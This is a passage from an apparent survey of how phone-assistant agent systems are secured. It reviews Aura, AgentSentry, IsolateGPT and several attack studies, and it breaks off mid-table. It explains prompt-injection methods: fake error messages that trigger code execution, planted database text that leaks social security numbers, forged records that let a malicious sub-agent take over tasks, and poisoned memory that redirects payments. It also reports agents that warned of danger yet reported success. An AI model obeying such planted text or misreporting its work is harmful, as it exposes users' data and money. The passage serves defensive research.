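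The coordinator then passes the amount to the shop agent, which sends it to the shop's server, a listed domain. Aura's labels record only whether data is trustworthy, so they don't mark the amount as private. They could still trigger a confirmation card, since anything from a third-party app counts as tainted. But the label would have to stay attached to the amount in a sandbox where the attacker chooses every output and can disguise the amount before sending it. In the follow-up, Zou and colleagues add a second label for confidentiality.

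If the date is false, the coordinator asks the calendar agent to create an event on 21 December and the messaging agent to text Ana. Both actions use the tainted date, so if Aura treats both as sensitive calls, the user sees two confirmation cards. The cards would probably expose a fraudulent link in the text to Ana, but the user asked for the date because they did not know it, so they will most likely approve both.

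The table sorts Aura's checks by what decides the outcome once an attacker controls the shop agent.

| Check | What decides | Effect on a compromised shop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and S_max | Fixed rule | It cannot use calendar, message or bank functions itself |
| Session tokens and signatures | Fixed rule | It cannot pose as another agent, but can lie under its own name |
| Domain list | Fixed rule | It cannot contact unlisted servers, but can send anything to the shop's |
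| Tagging results as data | Coordinator's model | It fails to steer the coordinator if the model ignores the text |
| Runtime Alignment Validator | A second model | The validator may stop an action that does not fit the request |
| Taint labels | Fixed rule if the label is right, then the user | The user sees the date or text before an agent acts on it |

So fixed rules prevent the shop agent from opening another app, as long as it cannot bypass the Agent Kernel. Whether it can get another app's data or make another agent misbehave depends on two models and a person.

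Because app agents return structured results, the Agent Kernel could easily accept only a date from the shop agent, so the message about the payment would not reach the coordinator. Aura as published has no such rule, and its app agents return material as varied as search results and payment quotes.

Neither the coordinator nor the Agent Kernel sees the raw content inside an app, which Zou and colleagues call contextual blindness. A harmless-looking instruction to post a comment could therefore produce a hateful one. To deal with this, they set guidelines for the developers of app agents, such as filtering inputs, refusing harmful content and using strict rules for money transfers. A compromised agent will ignore the guidelines, but an uncompromised banking agent with strict transfer rules can still refuse a request from a coordinator that the shop agent has misled.

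### What Aura's evaluation measured

Zou and colleagues tested Aura on 80 tasks from *MobileSafetyBench* (2024), a set of phone tasks for agents that control Android emulators. Thirty-five were ordinary errands, such as setting an alarm or booking a ticket. The other 45 were high-risk, and an attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the harmful instruction. They compared Aura with two versions of Doubao Mobile Assistant, a commercial phone agent that works from screenshots.

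| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time per task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, standard | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | About 441 seconds | 19 of 45 (42.2%) |
| Doubao, Pro | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | About 513 seconds | 18 of 45 (40.0%) |
| Aura | 33 of 35 (94.3%) | About 69 seconds | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |

Only 10 of the 45 high-risk tasks involved prompt injection, and both Doubao versions resisted all 10. The whole improvement in attack success therefore came from the other 35 tasks, which concerned ethics, offensive content, private information and bias. *MobileSafetyBench* defines safety as resisting malicious instructions and avoiding harmful side effects during a task. It therefore tests whether an agent refuses to do harm, but not whether the harm stays contained after an attacker has taken over one agent.

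Ten injection tasks would be too few in any case, because an agent that fell for one injection in four would still resist all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). Zou and colleagues do not break down Aura's own results by category, so its two failures may or may not have been on injection tasks.

Doubao and Aura differed in more than their security. Doubao operated real app screens, while Aura ran on a simulated phone where the app agents called mock interfaces. Aura's coordinator and app agents all used Google's Gemini-3-Flash. A mock function that returns a clear "failed" or "done" is easier to work with than a screen that keeps changing, which probably explains much of the gain in speed and completion. It is unknown how much of the safety gain came from the Agent Kernel, because there was no run of Aura without it.

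Most importantly for containment, no reported trial put an attacker in control of an app agent. The researchers built all the app agents themselves, and they report no attempt to exceed S_max, reuse a stolen token or contact an unlisted server. The fixed rules may well work as intended, since they resemble checks that operating systems have performed for decades, but the benchmark results don't show whether they do.

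The individual cases show more about how the model-based parts behave. In one, the user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note saying not to include the passcode in the message. Doubao sent the passcode, but when Aura was given the same task, its validator blocked it. The validator had to follow a restriction it found in an app's content, so "treat app content only as data" cannot be the whole rule. An attacker who planted such a restriction might be able to block a legitimate message.

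In another case, the user asked for a comment endorsing a post that turned out to contain hate speech. The social network's app agent refused, and the Agent Kernel treated the refusal as final. This defence depended on the app agent, so it would be lost if an attacker controlled that agent.

The validator also caused one of Aura's two failures on ordinary tasks by classifying a harmless action as high-risk. In the other failure, the coordinator kept calling the same function until it reached the 800-second time limit. Zou and colleagues conclude that Aura is "practically deployable", but a simulation with mock interfaces supports the more modest claim that agents complete tasks faster and more reliably when apps offer them structured functions.

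### Access for one task at a time

The delivery task only requires the messaging agent to send one text to one person. Even if every fixed rule in Aura works perfectly and the agent never leaves the messaging app, it can still text anyone in the user's contacts, read old conversations and forward photos, because the app can do all of that.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, propose tying permissions to the user's task. They call this task-centric access control. Their system, AgentSentry, supervises one phone agent that works across apps, so it is not a per-app design, but its rules would fit one. It works in four steps:

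1. The user gives a command, and AgentSentry turns it into a structured description of the task.
2. From prepared templates, it builds a small set of rules that allow what this kind of task needs.
3. It intercepts every action the agent attempts and blocks the action unless a rule explicitly allows it.
4. When the task ends, it withdraws the permissions.

Each rule has the form

(Agent, Resource, Operation, Context) → Allow or Deny

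The context names the task and how long the rule lasts. A resource can be as narrow as emails from one sender.

In Cai and colleagues' demonstration, a user asked the agent to register an account with an app, which required a verification code from the user's email. The attacker's email contained the code, followed by an instruction to send all emails and private information to the attacker's address. The unprotected agent complied. AgentSentry's rules for the task allowed reading emails from the expected domain but not sending any, so it blocked the attempt to send. The agent still found the code and finished the registration.

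The model failed, in that the agent read the malicious email and tried to obey it, but the protection still worked, which is what containment requires. However, the test covered only one scenario on an Android emulator. Cai and colleagues do not report how often AgentSentry blocks legitimate actions or how well it works against an attacker who knows the rules. They also assume that the agent software is trustworthy and that attackers can only plant text.

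For the delivery task, the rules could look like this:

```
(shop agent,      order page,            read,   this task) → Allow
(calendar agent,  new event,             create, this task) → Allow
(messaging agent, conversation with Ana, send,   this task) → Allow
anything else                                               → Deny
```

The third rule prevents the messaging agent from texting anyone but Ana, even if it follows an instruction hidden in the delivery date, which a fixed plan did not guarantee. The rules also keep the banking agent out of the task, whatever the shop agent claims about a payment. The attacker can still influence what the message to Ana says, because this kind of rule limits only who receives it.

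### What each kind of limit adds

Limits by app and limits by task restrict different things. If each of the phone's four apps offered ten operations, we could illustrate the difference by counting those directly available to an attacker who controls whichever agent reads the order page.

| Arrangement | Operations directly available |
|---|---|
| One agent for all apps, no limits | 40 |
| One agent per app, no task limits | 10, all in the shop app |
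| One agent for all apps, limited to the task | 3: read the order, create an event, text Ana |
| One agent per app, limited to the task | 1: read the order |

With task limits alone, a planted seller message could still get the single agent to text Ana something false, since that agent both reads the message and has permission to text her. Using a separate agent for each app removes this direct route and leaves only the indirect one through the coordinator. The numbers don't measure how harmful each operation is, though one payment can do more harm than twenty searches.

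*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for agents in general, explicitly combines both limits. A capability determines whether an agent may request an operation on a resource, and a separate manifest sets a ceiling on what the current task may do. Both must allow an action, so a manifest cannot grant access that the agent lacks. Manifests derived from the original can only keep or narrow its ceiling.

*Agent libOS* also handles approvals more narrowly than Aura's fast mode. It can grant permission for one exact action, and it rechecks that the agent, the resource and the details have not changed before resuming that action. If the user approves a text to Ana this way, that approval does not cover a later text to someone else.

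In their follow-up to Aura, Zou and colleagues write the combined limit as an intersection:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

An agent may do only what its developer declared, the operator granted and the current context allows. On a phone, the developer's and operator's limits would typically confine the messaging agent to its app, and the context could confine it to Ana's conversation. A loose setting in one of these three limits cannot override a strict setting in another.

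But intersecting permissions causes problems when agents have to cooperate. Zou and colleagues also apply the rule to skills that work together, so a workflow gets only the permissions that all its skills share. If the rule is taken literally, a skill that reads orders and a skill that creates events share no permissions, and the delivery task could not run. Felt and colleagues found a similar problem with Android apps. A second rule in the follow-up requires every sub-agent's permissions to be a subset of its parent's. If the coordinator is the parent of all the app agents, it must hold every permission that any of them uses, even though it also reads all their replies.

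### Who decides what a task needs

How well task limits work depends on the rules that describe the task and when those rules are set. AgentSentry builds its rules from the user's command before the agent opens any email, so an attacker's text cannot influence them. Aura's coordinator derives P_req again for each step. Zou and colleagues say it does so from the user's instruction, but by then the same model has read the shop agent's reply. If an attacker gets the coordinator to add a payment check to the task, the attacker may also get the matching permissions, up to the banking agent's S_max.

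Phone agents do not reliably judge which permissions a task needs. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* finds that current agents apply no stable least-privilege policy when they answer permission dialogs. Their decisions varied with the requesting app, the task, the model and the kind of permission. Prompts that told the agents to be careful helped in some cases, but sometimes made them refuse permissions the task needed. The paper describes separating the agent that performs a task from whatever authorises it as promising but not yet properly tested.

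Rules can also be too strict. Many companies send verification codes through an outside mail service. In the registration example, if the template does not cover that service's domain, AgentSentry blocks the legitimate email. The system must then fail or ask the user to widen the rule.

When a phone agent acts by tapping, the software also has to work out what each tap would do. A function call such as "send email to this address" includes the operation and the recipient, but a tap gives only a point on the screen. Cai and colleagues do not explain how AgentSentry recognises that a particular tap would send a message. Checks of this kind have been much less effective in larger tests than in their demonstration. When Wu and colleagues adapted a task-scope check to phone agents, malicious apps still obtained the data in about 66% of trials, down from 94%.

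*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* says that fine-grained permissions remain uncommon in practice, citing the agent system IronClaw, whose sandboxed tools have four coarse permissions. Android's Computer Control likewise limits a session only by app.

In the follow-up to Aura, Zou and colleagues leave open who should write an agent's permission ceiling and how to check that a tool's declaration matches what it does. They have yet to test the system's speed or its security under attack. They treat a poor decision that breaks no policy as a reliability problem, which their security claims don't cover. One example would be a shop agent's messages leading the coordinator to request a bank balance, unless the task's rules exclude the bank.

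## Experiments on attacks that spread through the coordinator

Several research teams have tested what a coordinator does when one of its sub-agents returns an attacker's text. None used a phone; they tested text-based assistants whose sub-agents call functions, read files or query databases, so the results apply only partly to app agents. But the experiments do test how often a coordinator built on a language model acts on output from a compromised sub-agent, a question that access-control theory leaves open.

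### IsolateGPT, a separate process for every app

Chat assistants that support third-party apps, such as ride-hailing or email, came close to the per-app arrangement before phone agents did. In most of them, one model reads every app's description and results in a single conversation, so one app's text can influence how the model uses the others. *ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates the apps by running each in its own operating-system process with its own language model and memory, a unit called a spoke. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses the apps and carries messages between spokes.

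The hub contains a planner, which is a language model, and an operator, which is ordinary software that follows fixed steps. Suppose the email app needs a file from the cloud drive:

1. The email spoke tells the hub which function it needs. It can see a list of functions, but not which apps the user has installed.
2. The hub finds a suitable app and sends back the required format for the request and the reply.
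3. The email spoke fills in the request, and the hub passes it to the drive spoke.
4. The drive spoke replies in the agreed format, and the hub passes the reply back.

The user has to approve the call for help, the request and the reply, unless an earlier permission covers them. Software can check a date, a whole number or a web address, but it cannot detect an instruction hidden in free text, so the user has to read free-text messages. The hub compares each request with the plan its own model made before any app ran, and the dialog shows a warning if they don't match.

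An attack that stays inside one app is outside IsolateGPT's scope. The claim is that the attack cannot spread to other apps.

Wu, Roesner and colleagues tested this with 1,598 attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4 throughout. An existing benchmark of injected instructions supplied 1,054 of them, and the team added 544 aimed at data stored in the assistant itself. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a similar assistant without isolation. Grouped by the attacker's aim, the results were roughly as follows:

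| Attacker's aim | Attacks | Succeeded without isolation | Reached a permission dialog with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make another app do harm | 510 | 23% | 6% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | 34% | 15% |
| Steal data stored in the assistant | 544 | 3% | 2% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The last column counts attacks that got far enough for IsolateGPT to ask the user for approval, not attacks that succeeded. Every one of these dialogs carried a warning. If users always refused, no attack would succeed, and if they always approved, up to 7.6% of all attacks could. The IsolateGPT paper treats how people respond to such dialogs as a separate problem. Their responses matter most for attempts to steal another app's data, about one in seven of which reached the user.

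About 80% of the attacks failed even without isolation, because GPT-4 detected many of the injected instructions. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about attacks tailored to IsolateGPT.

Isolation made the assistant slower but not less accurate. When apps had to exchange data, requests took an average of 49 seconds instead of 25. In a sample of requests, the model calls cost 1.85 times as much.

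One case study became the basis for later attacks. In it, a user asks for the cheaper of two rides, and one of the two apps, Quick Ride, contains an instruction to add $10 to the fare of its rival, Metro Hail. The assistant without isolation added the $10. IsolateGPT reported both fares correctly, because Quick Ride's instruction affected only the model in its own spoke. A separate model with no app attached then compared the two fares, but it still had to read what both apps returned.

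### Three attacks through the hub

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) attacked IsolateGPT with the same two fare apps in *ACE*, which describes the hub in more detail. The hub's planner writes a full plan, but the hub keeps only the list of apps named in it. A second language model, the execution manager, then reads the user's request and all the results so far, and chooses which app to call next. App outputs therefore go straight into the context of a model that decides what happens.

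In one attack, the malicious app returned a claim that all fare-calculating apps were compromised and served illegal activities. The execution manager stopped before calling the honest app and reported a technical problem to the user. The user received no fare, although the honest app was working normally.

Another attack falsified the rival's price. After Metro Hail had returned its correct fare, Quick Ride returned an instruction to report a normal fare for Quick Ride and an inflated one for Metro Hail. The model in Quick Ride's spoke repeated the instruction word for word, and the execution manager followed it. Isolation had stopped the same fraud in the original case study. The fraud worked this time because the instruction arrived as an app's result.

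Li and colleagues removed the rival altogether by using the description of itself that each app gives the planner. Quick Ride's description included an instruction to leave Metro Hail out of any fare request. The planner followed the instruction, and the user saw a single fare with no sign that another app had been available.

The attacks that stopped the task and falsified the fare relied on the hub's trust in app outputs. They work even if every app description is honest, so they directly contradict the claim that an attack cannot spread beyond the compromised app. The attack on the planner relied on trust in app descriptions. IsolateGPT assumes that someone reviews these before an app reaches the store, and a careful reviewer could well notice an instruction for the planner to exclude a competitor.

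Li and colleagues demonstrated each attack on one request and gave no success rates, so their examples show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work. In all three, the separate processes worked as intended, and Quick Ride never opened Metro Hail or read its data. Quick Ride failed only the third test of containment, because it made other components mislead the user. A compromised shop agent on a phone could similarly report that the calendar is unavailable, and the coordinator might then drop the event without trying the calendar agent.

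### When an honest sub-agent passes on a false error

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured success rates for a closely related attack in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. The attacker controlled only a web page or a file, and all the sub-agents were honest. In AutoGen, for example, separate agents browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it.

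The attack exploited the fact that a coordinator treats the text of a page as content but treats an error message as information about how the task is going, and changes its plan accordingly. The attacker's page or file contained a fake error message saying that the user's file would open only if someone ran it as a program. The agent that read this message passed it on to the coordinator as its own status report. The coordinator then told the code-running agent to run the file, which gave the attacker remote access to the computer. The reading agent was a confused deputy, because the attacker's request reached the coordinator under the name of a trusted sub-agent.

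Attacks using a malicious web page succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials on average across models, depending on the framework and how its agents took turns. The rate for individual combinations of model and framework ranged from 2% to 100%. Injected instructions of kinds known from earlier research, which simply told an agent what to do, succeeded in at most about 1% of trials.

A GPT-4o system never ran malicious code when a user directly asked it to, but it did so in 58% to 90% of trials when the same kind of request arrived as an error message on a web page. Testing the model alone can therefore reveal little about the system's vulnerability to such attacks.

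Refusals and warnings by individual agents did not reliably stop the attack. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself and added a note saying not to execute it. The code-running agent executed it anyway. In several other runs, a coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the coordinator, which then told the agent to run it.

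Triedman and colleagues also tested having the agents take turns in a fixed order, so no coordinator chose which agent acted next. The attack still succeeded in 58% of trials on average. A fixed order is a weaker restriction than a plan written for the task, because the code-running agent gets a turn whether or not the task needs it. Even so, a fixed order gives little protection if each agent still reads the others' free text.

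Most phones would have no app agent that runs arbitrary code, so the damage would depend on the most powerful agent the coordinator can call, such as one for payments or system settings. But false error reports suit phone tasks well, because apps often ask people to log in again, confirm an address or verify a payment. A coordinator that handles these interruptions automatically is more useful, but it also gives a compromised shop agent a plausible way to ask for almost anything.

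### A data leak in which every agent had permission

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access control prevents such attacks. The test system has a coordinator, a database agent that turns questions into queries, and an email agent. The database has a public table of employees and a private table with their social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when working for a user who has access to it. When working for anyone else, it cannot even find out that the table exists.

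An attacker without access therefore has to wait for someone who has it. The attack goes through five steps:

1. The attacker plants an instruction in the public table, in a field for department names.
2. A user with access asks an ordinary question, such as which department an employee works in.
3. The database agent reads the planted text and retrieves all the social security numbers.
4. Its reply to the coordinator includes the numbers and says that someone must send them to a certain address.
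5. The coordinator passes this on, and the email agent sends the numbers to the attacker.

No component exceeded its permissions:

| Component | What it did | Why the rules allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Read the private table | The user who asked had access |
| Coordinator | Passed the numbers to the email agent | It may call both agents |
| Email agent | Sent the numbers to an outside address | It may write to any address |

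*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) treats this as a problem separate from prompt injection. Even if no injection succeeded, a system that delegates work would need rules for the whole chain, because checking each access separately does not show whether the combination is allowed. In OMNI-LEAK, a rule that the email agent may write only to people the user has named would have blocked the last step.

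The researchers wrote ten attacks, each in two versions. In the explicit version, the attacker knows the name of the private table and uses it. In the implicit version, the attacker does not know how the database is organised. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three database sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs per model (10 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 10). A run counted as a leak only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

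Naik and colleagues report the expected number of queries per leak, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successful attacks, rounded up. A lower number means a more vulnerable system. These are the results for the medium-sized database, with 500 runs behind each number:

| Model used for all agents | Explicit attack | Implicit attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 34 |
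| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 20 |
| o4-mini | No leak | No leak |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leak | No leak |

Hiding the structure of the database helped somewhat, but three of the five models still leaked. o4-mini leaked once in its 3,000 runs, on the smallest database. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked, and it often flagged the planted text as suspicious. The attacks also tended to make the models answer the user's question incorrectly. GPT-4.1 answered 98% of questions correctly on the medium database without an attack and about 64% with one, so an attentive user might notice that something was wrong.

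Claude Sonnet 4, which had not leaked data in the earlier attack, did leak it in a slightly different one. Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table, but kept the rest of the wording almost the same. With the explicit version, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked about once every 9 to 12 queries. The researchers suspect its safety training covered phishing, which made a request to email data to a stranger look suspicious, but they did not test this explanation.

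The copying attack can also be used to test whether the coordinator itself adds to the danger. Yang and colleagues recommend removing the link between agents, repeating the attack, and checking whether the failure becomes rarer or disappears. Without this comparison, researchers may blame the cooperation of several agents for a weakness that one agent has by itself. Under the implicit version of the attack, GPT-4.1 leaked once every 167 to 250 queries as a lone database agent, and once every 42 to 63 with a coordinator between it and the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended the other way, leaking once every 23 to 39 queries alone and once every 24 to 62 with a coordinator. A coordinator can evidently make leaks more frequent, but it does not do so for every model.

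### A strong coordinator with weak sub-agents

A phone maker might use a capable model as the coordinator and cheaper ones as app agents. Naik and colleagues paired their most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini. They tested both ways of dividing the roles, in six conditions each.

| Coordinator | Database and email agents | Queries per leak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 and 250 in two conditions, no leak in the other four |
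| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | Between 6 and 16 in all six conditions |

The strong coordinator, Claude Sonnet 4, gave little protection because it never received the attacker's original text, which might have revealed the attack. GPT-4.1 mini, working as the database agent, had paraphrased the instruction so that it no longer looked like an attack. A sub-agent can thus pass on the effect of an injection while removing the evidence of it, without any intent to deceive.

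The test changed both sub-agents together, so it does not separate the effect of the agent that read the planted text from that of the agent that sent the email. The result suggests that models that read untrusted content directly need to be at least as resistant as the coordinator. Many designs use less resistant models for this, because reading a screen and extracting a date seems easy.

This weakness also affects coordinators that handle app agents' results carefully. In MobileSteward, for example, the coordinator summarises each app agent's result for the later steps. Each summary could turn an attacker's sentence into one that appears to come from the system.

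### What one success in 500 means

The rate for o4-mini on the smallest database, one leak in 500 runs, sounds reassuring. But an attacker's text can stay in place while many requests pass over it. If each exposed request leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in n requests is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/500, this gives:

| Exposed requests | Chance of at least one leak |
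|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 347 | 50% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,497 | 95% |

An exposed request is one during which the agent reads the planted text. Naik and colleagues give the example of a company with 100 employees, where a leak rate of 1 in 500 exposed requests could produce a leak within five days. That assumes each employee makes one exposed request per day. The expected number of leaks after those 500 requests is one, but there is a 37% chance that none has occurred.

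On a single phone, the risk builds up more slowly. Someone whose agent reads one malicious seller message a week would reach 100 exposures after almost two years, and the chance of a leak by then would be 18%. An attacker who sends one such message to each of a million phones can expect about 2,000 leaks. The same rate may therefore be tolerable for one user and still make the attack worthwhile for the attacker.

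Real attempts are not independent, though. Suppose one of ten attack wordings works once in 50 requests and the other nine never work. The average rate is again 1 in 500. But an attacker who plants one wording at random has at most a 10% chance of success, however many requests follow. An attacker who can test the wordings beforehand will plant the one that works and have an 87% chance of success within 100 requests. In the experiment, only one of the four kinds of attack worked against o4-mini, so an average over all four probably underestimates a well-prepared attacker's chance of success.

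Claude Sonnet 4 had zero leaks in 3,000 runs, but its true leak rate may not be zero. If the runs had been independent, the result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. This estimate applies only to the ten attacks that the researchers wrote.

### Coordinators built on 2026 models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025. Two studies from autumn 2026 used newer models, and both found that coordinators still give a malicious sub-agent more influence than its role justifies.

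Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) wrote *The Show-Up Attack* partly with phones in mind. They mention ByteDance's Doubao phone, where an agent in the operating system coordinates app-level sub-agents that hold user information the operating system's agent cannot access directly. They tested a simulated system instead of that phone. It has a coordinator and nine sub-agents for services such as messages, payments and the web, and each sub-agent can use only the tools on its own list.

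The malicious sub-agent tries to get involved in tasks outside its role. It can act only when the coordinator gives it a legitimate job. While doing that job, it tells the coordinator that its role has grown, or invents records of handling other kinds of requests before. The researchers then gave the coordinator two to four unrelated tasks and counted how often it consulted the malicious agent or handed it the work.

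With the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, as the attacker each time, one attempt had these effects when the malicious agent acted without help from other agents:

| Coordinator | Unrelated tasks in which it involved the malicious agent | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73% | 87% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 91% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 58% | 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 56% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39% | 92% |
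| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32% | 93% |

Most tasks still succeeded, so users would have had little reason to suspect an attack. GPT-5.6-Sol was the most vulnerable coordinator tested, even though Zhang and colleagues describe it as a strong agent model. More capable models may be more likely to follow a plausible reorganisation of the work, but six models are too few to establish a pattern.

False evidence was much more effective than unsupported claims or pressure. When Gemini-3.6-Flash played all the roles, an unsupported claim to a larger role worked in 16% of tasks, while forged records worked in 99% and getting honest agents to recommend the malicious one worked in 97%. When accomplices refused to work unless the coordinator went through the malicious agent, the coordinator gave in 19% of the time.

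The tool lists were enforced throughout, so the malicious agent never gained direct access to another service. But in many cases the coordinator handed the malicious agent the whole task, and it passed the work to the right agent, collected the result and reported back. With GPT-5.6-Sol as coordinator, this happened in 70% of the unrelated tasks. This let the malicious agent see requests and results that belonged to other services, so the system failed the second test of containment as well as the third.

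Requiring every assignment to go through the coordinator removes part of this danger, and Aura's Agent Kernel already prevents app agents from contacting each other directly. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a rule, an attack that used honest agents' recommendations no longer let the malicious agent take over any tasks, but coordinators still consulted that agent in more than 85% of tasks. An explicit warning in the coordinator's prompt reduced the success rate of unsupported claims against GPT-5.6-Sol from 83% to 26%, but had little effect on attacks in which a sub-agent pretended its earlier job was still going on.

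The formula for independent requests also understates the danger of repeated attempts, because a coordinator that keeps its history accumulates the claims. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, three attacks in a continuous series of tasks raised the success rate of the unsupported claim to 100%. The claims can also outlast the conversation if the system saves them to memory.

The attack can work even if the coordinator fixes its plan before any agent replies. Suppose the user asks about the parcel on Monday, and the shop agent adds to its reply that it now also handles payments. On Tuesday, the user asks the phone to pay Ana back for lunch. The coordinator writes a new plan before any agent replies, but Monday's conversation is still in its context, so it may send the payment request to the shop agent first. A plan is free of untrusted influence only if the model that writes it sees none of the replies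 from earlier tasks.

#### Trust in a sub-agent's label

Coordinators also judge a sub-agent by its name. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as coordinators in three agent programs that work on files and code. Each coordinator could call four sub-agents, one of which had a harmful goal. The coordinator saw a label with information about each sub-agent's model, such as its name, whether it was a top or a cheaper version, or whether it came from the same developer as the coordinator's model. Some labels were false.

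The coordinator obtained the harmful agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly identified which sub-agents came from its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In the paper's worked examples, the selection of models changed along with the label, so the label may not explain the whole difference. But swapping the displayed model names had a similar, smaller effect. The harmful agent then received work in 79.1% of tasks, up from 64.2%.

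The study's main result is that when another sub-agent contradicted the harmful advice, the coordinator still followed the advice or let the harmful agent carry it out in 72.0% of runs, on average across 16 combinations of coordinator and program. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 48.6% of such runs and Kimi-K3 in 92.0% in one of the programs. Mao and colleagues record a harmful agent keeping control after a contradiction in only 760 of all 27,826 runs, or about 3%. More often, no other sub-agent contradicted the harmful advice. Even when the coordinator had to consult all four sub-agents, almost half of the tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

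Following the advice did not always lead to harm either. Kimi-K3 had the lowest harm score of any coordinator in that program, despite its 92.0%. The percentage therefore measures how coordinators weigh conflicting reports, not the attack success rate.

When the researchers gave one coordinator model proof that the labels were genuine, the average harm score rose in all three programs, from 17.6 to 24.1 in the worst case. Hiding the labels worked better and improved 20 of 24 measurements. In phone designs that give agents signed identities, as Aura does, a signature stops a shop agent from posing as the bank, but it may also make the coordinator more willing to believe a genuine shop agent that an attacker controls. The labels in this study named AI models, and nobody has shown that well-known shop or bank brands have the same effect.

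### How far the results apply to phones

The mechanism carries over more reliably than the percentages. A false error, a forged record or a disguised instruction can mislead any coordinator that reads free text from an app agent and then chooses the next step, whether the app agent got its information from a function call or a screenshot. An app agent that works from the screen may pass on more of the attacker's material, because it can send back screenshots along with its summary.

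The percentages depend on details that differ on a phone. Triedman and colleagues gave their systems an agent that could run any program, and Naik and colleagues gave theirs an agent that could email anyone. A phone that limits the messaging agent to Ana's conversation for the current task would block the final step of the OMNI-LEAK attack, even if every model followed the attacker's instructions. None of the attacks was tested against a coordinator that accepts only a date or a number from a sub-agent. IsolateGPT could check such values automatically, but its apps could also exchange ordinary text.

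The experiments also leave out the attack that matters most in the delivery example, where a compromised shop agent gets the coordinator to fetch data from the banking agent. In OMNI-LEAK, the database agent that read the planted text already had access to the private data, so the attacker only had to get it sent out. The shop agent holds no bank data and would have to obtain it first. Wu, Roesner and colleagues tested theft between apps, but with isolation in place they counted permission dialogs rather than thefts. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the malicious agent became involved in other tasks, but didn't measure what data it collected. A direct test would put an attacker in control of one app agent on a phone with enforced app limits, and count how often another app's data reaches that agent.

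## Experiments on attacks that spread through shared memory

An attack through the coordinator takes effect while a task is running, but text that an attacker plants in a memory that several agents read or write can reach a task the user starts a week later in another app. Most measurements of such delayed attacks date from 2026 and come from chat, email and office assistants. None used a phone with one agent per app, so the rates are only a rough guide to what would happen on such a phone.

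### How a store delays an attack

*MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, distinguishes short-term memory, which lets an agent carry information between apps within one task, from long-term memory, which holds skills and knowledge gathered across tasks. Several agents can share long-term memory. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which one agent records the user's lasting preferences, another records current goals and obstacles, and a third uses both records to answer questions.

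Suppose an attacker controls the shop agent, and the user asks when a parcel will arrive. The shop agent returns the correct date. It also saves an entry in the shared memory listing the attacker's account number as Ana's preferred account for transfers. The next week, the user asks the phone to pay Ana back for lunch. The coordinator gives the job to the banking agent, which looks up Ana, finds the entry and sends the money to the attacker.

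Every agent stayed inside its own app, and the shop agent took no part in the payment. But the shop agent still caused the banking agent to act against the user's wishes, so the system fails the third test of containment. A fixed plan does not prevent this if one of its steps is to look up an account number in the shared memory. By the time of that lookup, the text that started the attack is no longer in any model's context, and nobody can tell where the number came from unless the memory entry records its source.

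A stored entry may even receive more trust than the text it came from. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that many assistants load memories into the system prompt, the most trusted part of a model's input. Defences that treat tool output as untrusted then no longer apply.

Stored text can also make an agent leak data. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent answers a question by reading a document that contains a hidden rule, and stores the rule. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the rule makes the agent add the attacker's account as an attendee, which reveals the appointment.

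For any of this to work, an agent has to store the entry, another has to retrieve it, and that agent has to act on it:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

An attack can therefore have a high success rate at one step but a low success rate overall. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against treating the success rate of the last step as that of the whole attack.

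### From a false memory to a harmful action

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three steps separately. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then had assistants process the documents. Each instruction was meant to make the assistant store an invented fact about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The researchers then opened a new session without the document and gave the assistant a task either related or unrelated to the false memory.

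The table covers false memories intended to influence later actions, in tests with related tasks. A separate language model managed the memory, deciding what to store and retrieve. The last column is the measured retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which agents acted on the false memories.

| Model | False memory stored | Acted on once retrieved | Estimated rate if the entry is already stored |
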